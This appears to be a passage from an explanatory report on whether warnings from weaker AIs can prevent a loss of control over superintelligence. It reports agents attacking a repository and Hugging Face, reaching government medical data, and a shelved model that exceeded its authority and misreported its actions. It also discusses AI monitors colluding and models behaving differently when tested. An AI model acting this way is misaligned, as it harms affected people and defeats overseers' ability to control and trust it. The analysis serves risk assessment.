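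Having only one chance makes failure worse, but not necessarily likely. NASA's first two attempts to land on Mars, with the Viking landers in 1976, both worked. Building a safe superintelligence could be much harder than landing on Mars. How much harder depends on how well lessons from weaker AIs carry over, as MIRI's defenders and critics found when they argued about the dragon.

If the argument is right, safety methods might work for years and then fail the first time it really matters. The argument applies most clearly to takeover, which is irreversible by definition. If an AI gained a deadly weapon and then lost it, or even killed a million people before somebody stopped it, survivors could learn from the disaster. The argument is therefore a better reason to fear losing control forever than to think that people could never take the power to kill away from an AI.

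### The warnings of 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan call the public reaction to the summer's incidents fierce given how little harm the incidents did, and credit AI safety campaigners with keeping up the pressure. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, reports that by late September several states and cities had taken new action, but a bipartisan safety bill in Congress had stalled. She sees the alarm as partly another hype cycle that benefits AI companies. So people noticed the danger, but many disagreed about what it meant, and the national government was slow to act.

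People were also slow to notice some incidents. In September, details were still emerging about OpenAI agents that had used an old wiki to communicate and had attacked a software repository. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says that when OpenAI's agents got into Australian government medical data, the company apparently didn't tell officials for weeks.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authority and one of whether it reported what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, also said the model was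 willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

All four stages worked in this case. OpenAI noticed the problem before any customer had the model, took it seriously, decided to cancel the launch and was able to do so. The decision had downsides for OpenAI, since it came a day before the company's annual event for developers and led some users to say they would switch to Anthropic.

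But a model that deliberately did well on the tests would have passed them. Cancelling a release also doesn't remove a model from the company's own computers, where the summer's attacks began. Jain acknowledged that development has to be safe inside the company too. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for future versions while it worked on the problems, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared seven weeks later. The company may have fixed the problems quickly, or may have felt unable to wait much longer.

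Jackson praises the decision but thinks such decisions shouldn't be left to private companies. OpenAI has strong financial reasons to release its best model, and competitors further behind have even stronger reasons to ignore a warning. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies can release them.

Outside testers might also notice things a company misses. In OpenAI's own tests, the earlier GPT-6 Astra never broke into the surrounding systems. But on the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Jackson notes that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, although it also attacked targets it had described as real. The tests were different, so both results may be right.

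Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people's ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI's abilities. If so, this is a problem for the continuity hypothesis, since the agents of 2026 gave a useful warning largely because they were clumsy, and later agents may not be.

### Whether other AIs would help

People can't review everything that thousands of fast agents do, so defenders will probably need their own AIs. Narayanan wants regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like the two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that ended in 2016. The defending programs had to respond in seconds, and he thinks defenders will need similar speed to keep the advantage.

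Cotra is less sure that people can rely on some AIs to keep others in check. If powerful AIs are systematically misaligned, they might coordinate against human control. Suppose a company has five AI guards, each with a 50 percent chance of reporting an attempt. If the guards are independent, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one reports it. That chance falls to 50 percent if they are copies with the same flaw, because either all of them report it or none do.

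Real guards would probably fall in between. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that in late 2025 three companies supplied 88 percent of the language models that businesses paid to use. They worry that as a few similar models replace many human decision-makers, mistakes that used to be independent will be shared.

AIs would be most likely to side with one another if they were copies of one model or had similar goals from similar training. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents cooperated that summer, but nearly all were copies of one model and faced the same kind of test. *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026) compares rules that assess each model separately to bank regulation before the financial crisis, which examined individual banks and missed the danger in the system as a whole.

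AIs with very different goals have less reason to trust one another. If they took over together, each would depend on the others to share what they had won, because no court could enforce their agreement. People might persuade one of the AIs to report the plan by offering it something it wanted, if it trusted them to keep their word. People would then have to check whether the report was true, since an AI could also accuse an innocent rival.

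Rivalry between AIs could prevent a takeover but still allow them to gain the power to kill. If AIs armed themselves against one another, people might end up living among several armed AIs, each with a good reason to keep its weapons.

### Large jumps and fast ones

How many warnings people get depends on how much each new model improves on the last. If an AI starts making dangerous but clumsy attempts at 70 points on a scale of ability and can succeed at 100, people would get warnings only from models that score between 70 and 100.

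| Improvement with each new model | Models that give a warning |
|---|---|
| 10 points | Three |
| 15 points | Two |
| 40 points | One, with a 25% chance of none |
| 60 points | One, with a 50% chance of none |

People also need time to respond. If AI gains 10 points every six months, it takes 18 months to get from 70 to 100, or about eight weeks if progress becomes ten times faster. Chin and colleagues cite the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as a case where humanity noticed a danger, decided what to do and did it. But 13 years passed between the first scientific warning in 1974 and the treaty restricting them.

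Delays are also more dangerous when an AI works quickly. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face. In that time, an AI that worked 50 times faster than people, like the company in Aguirre's example, could do what would take people more than a year.

Progress might speed up sharply if AIs took over the research that improves them. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists possible obstacles, such as the cost of experiments, but finds none decisive. The acceleration might also come just as dangerous abilities emerged and older alignment methods stopped working. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, Davidson (2025) wants companies to start looking for early signs of acceleration, and to pause development if these appear before protective measures are in place.

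Progress could also be gradual inside a company but look sudden from outside. Cotra worries that companies will use their best AIs mainly to build better AIs, and sell the public only enough AI services to pay for that work. A company might then see several warnings while governments and the people defending hospitals and power grids saw none. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely, because he expects AIs to learn much of what they need from customers.

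Cotra and Narayanan agree that the way to find out is to require companies to be more open about how they use AI internally. When Cotra asked, Narayanan said his views would change substantially if he saw AIs inside these companies rapidly gaining the authority of team leaders, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money.
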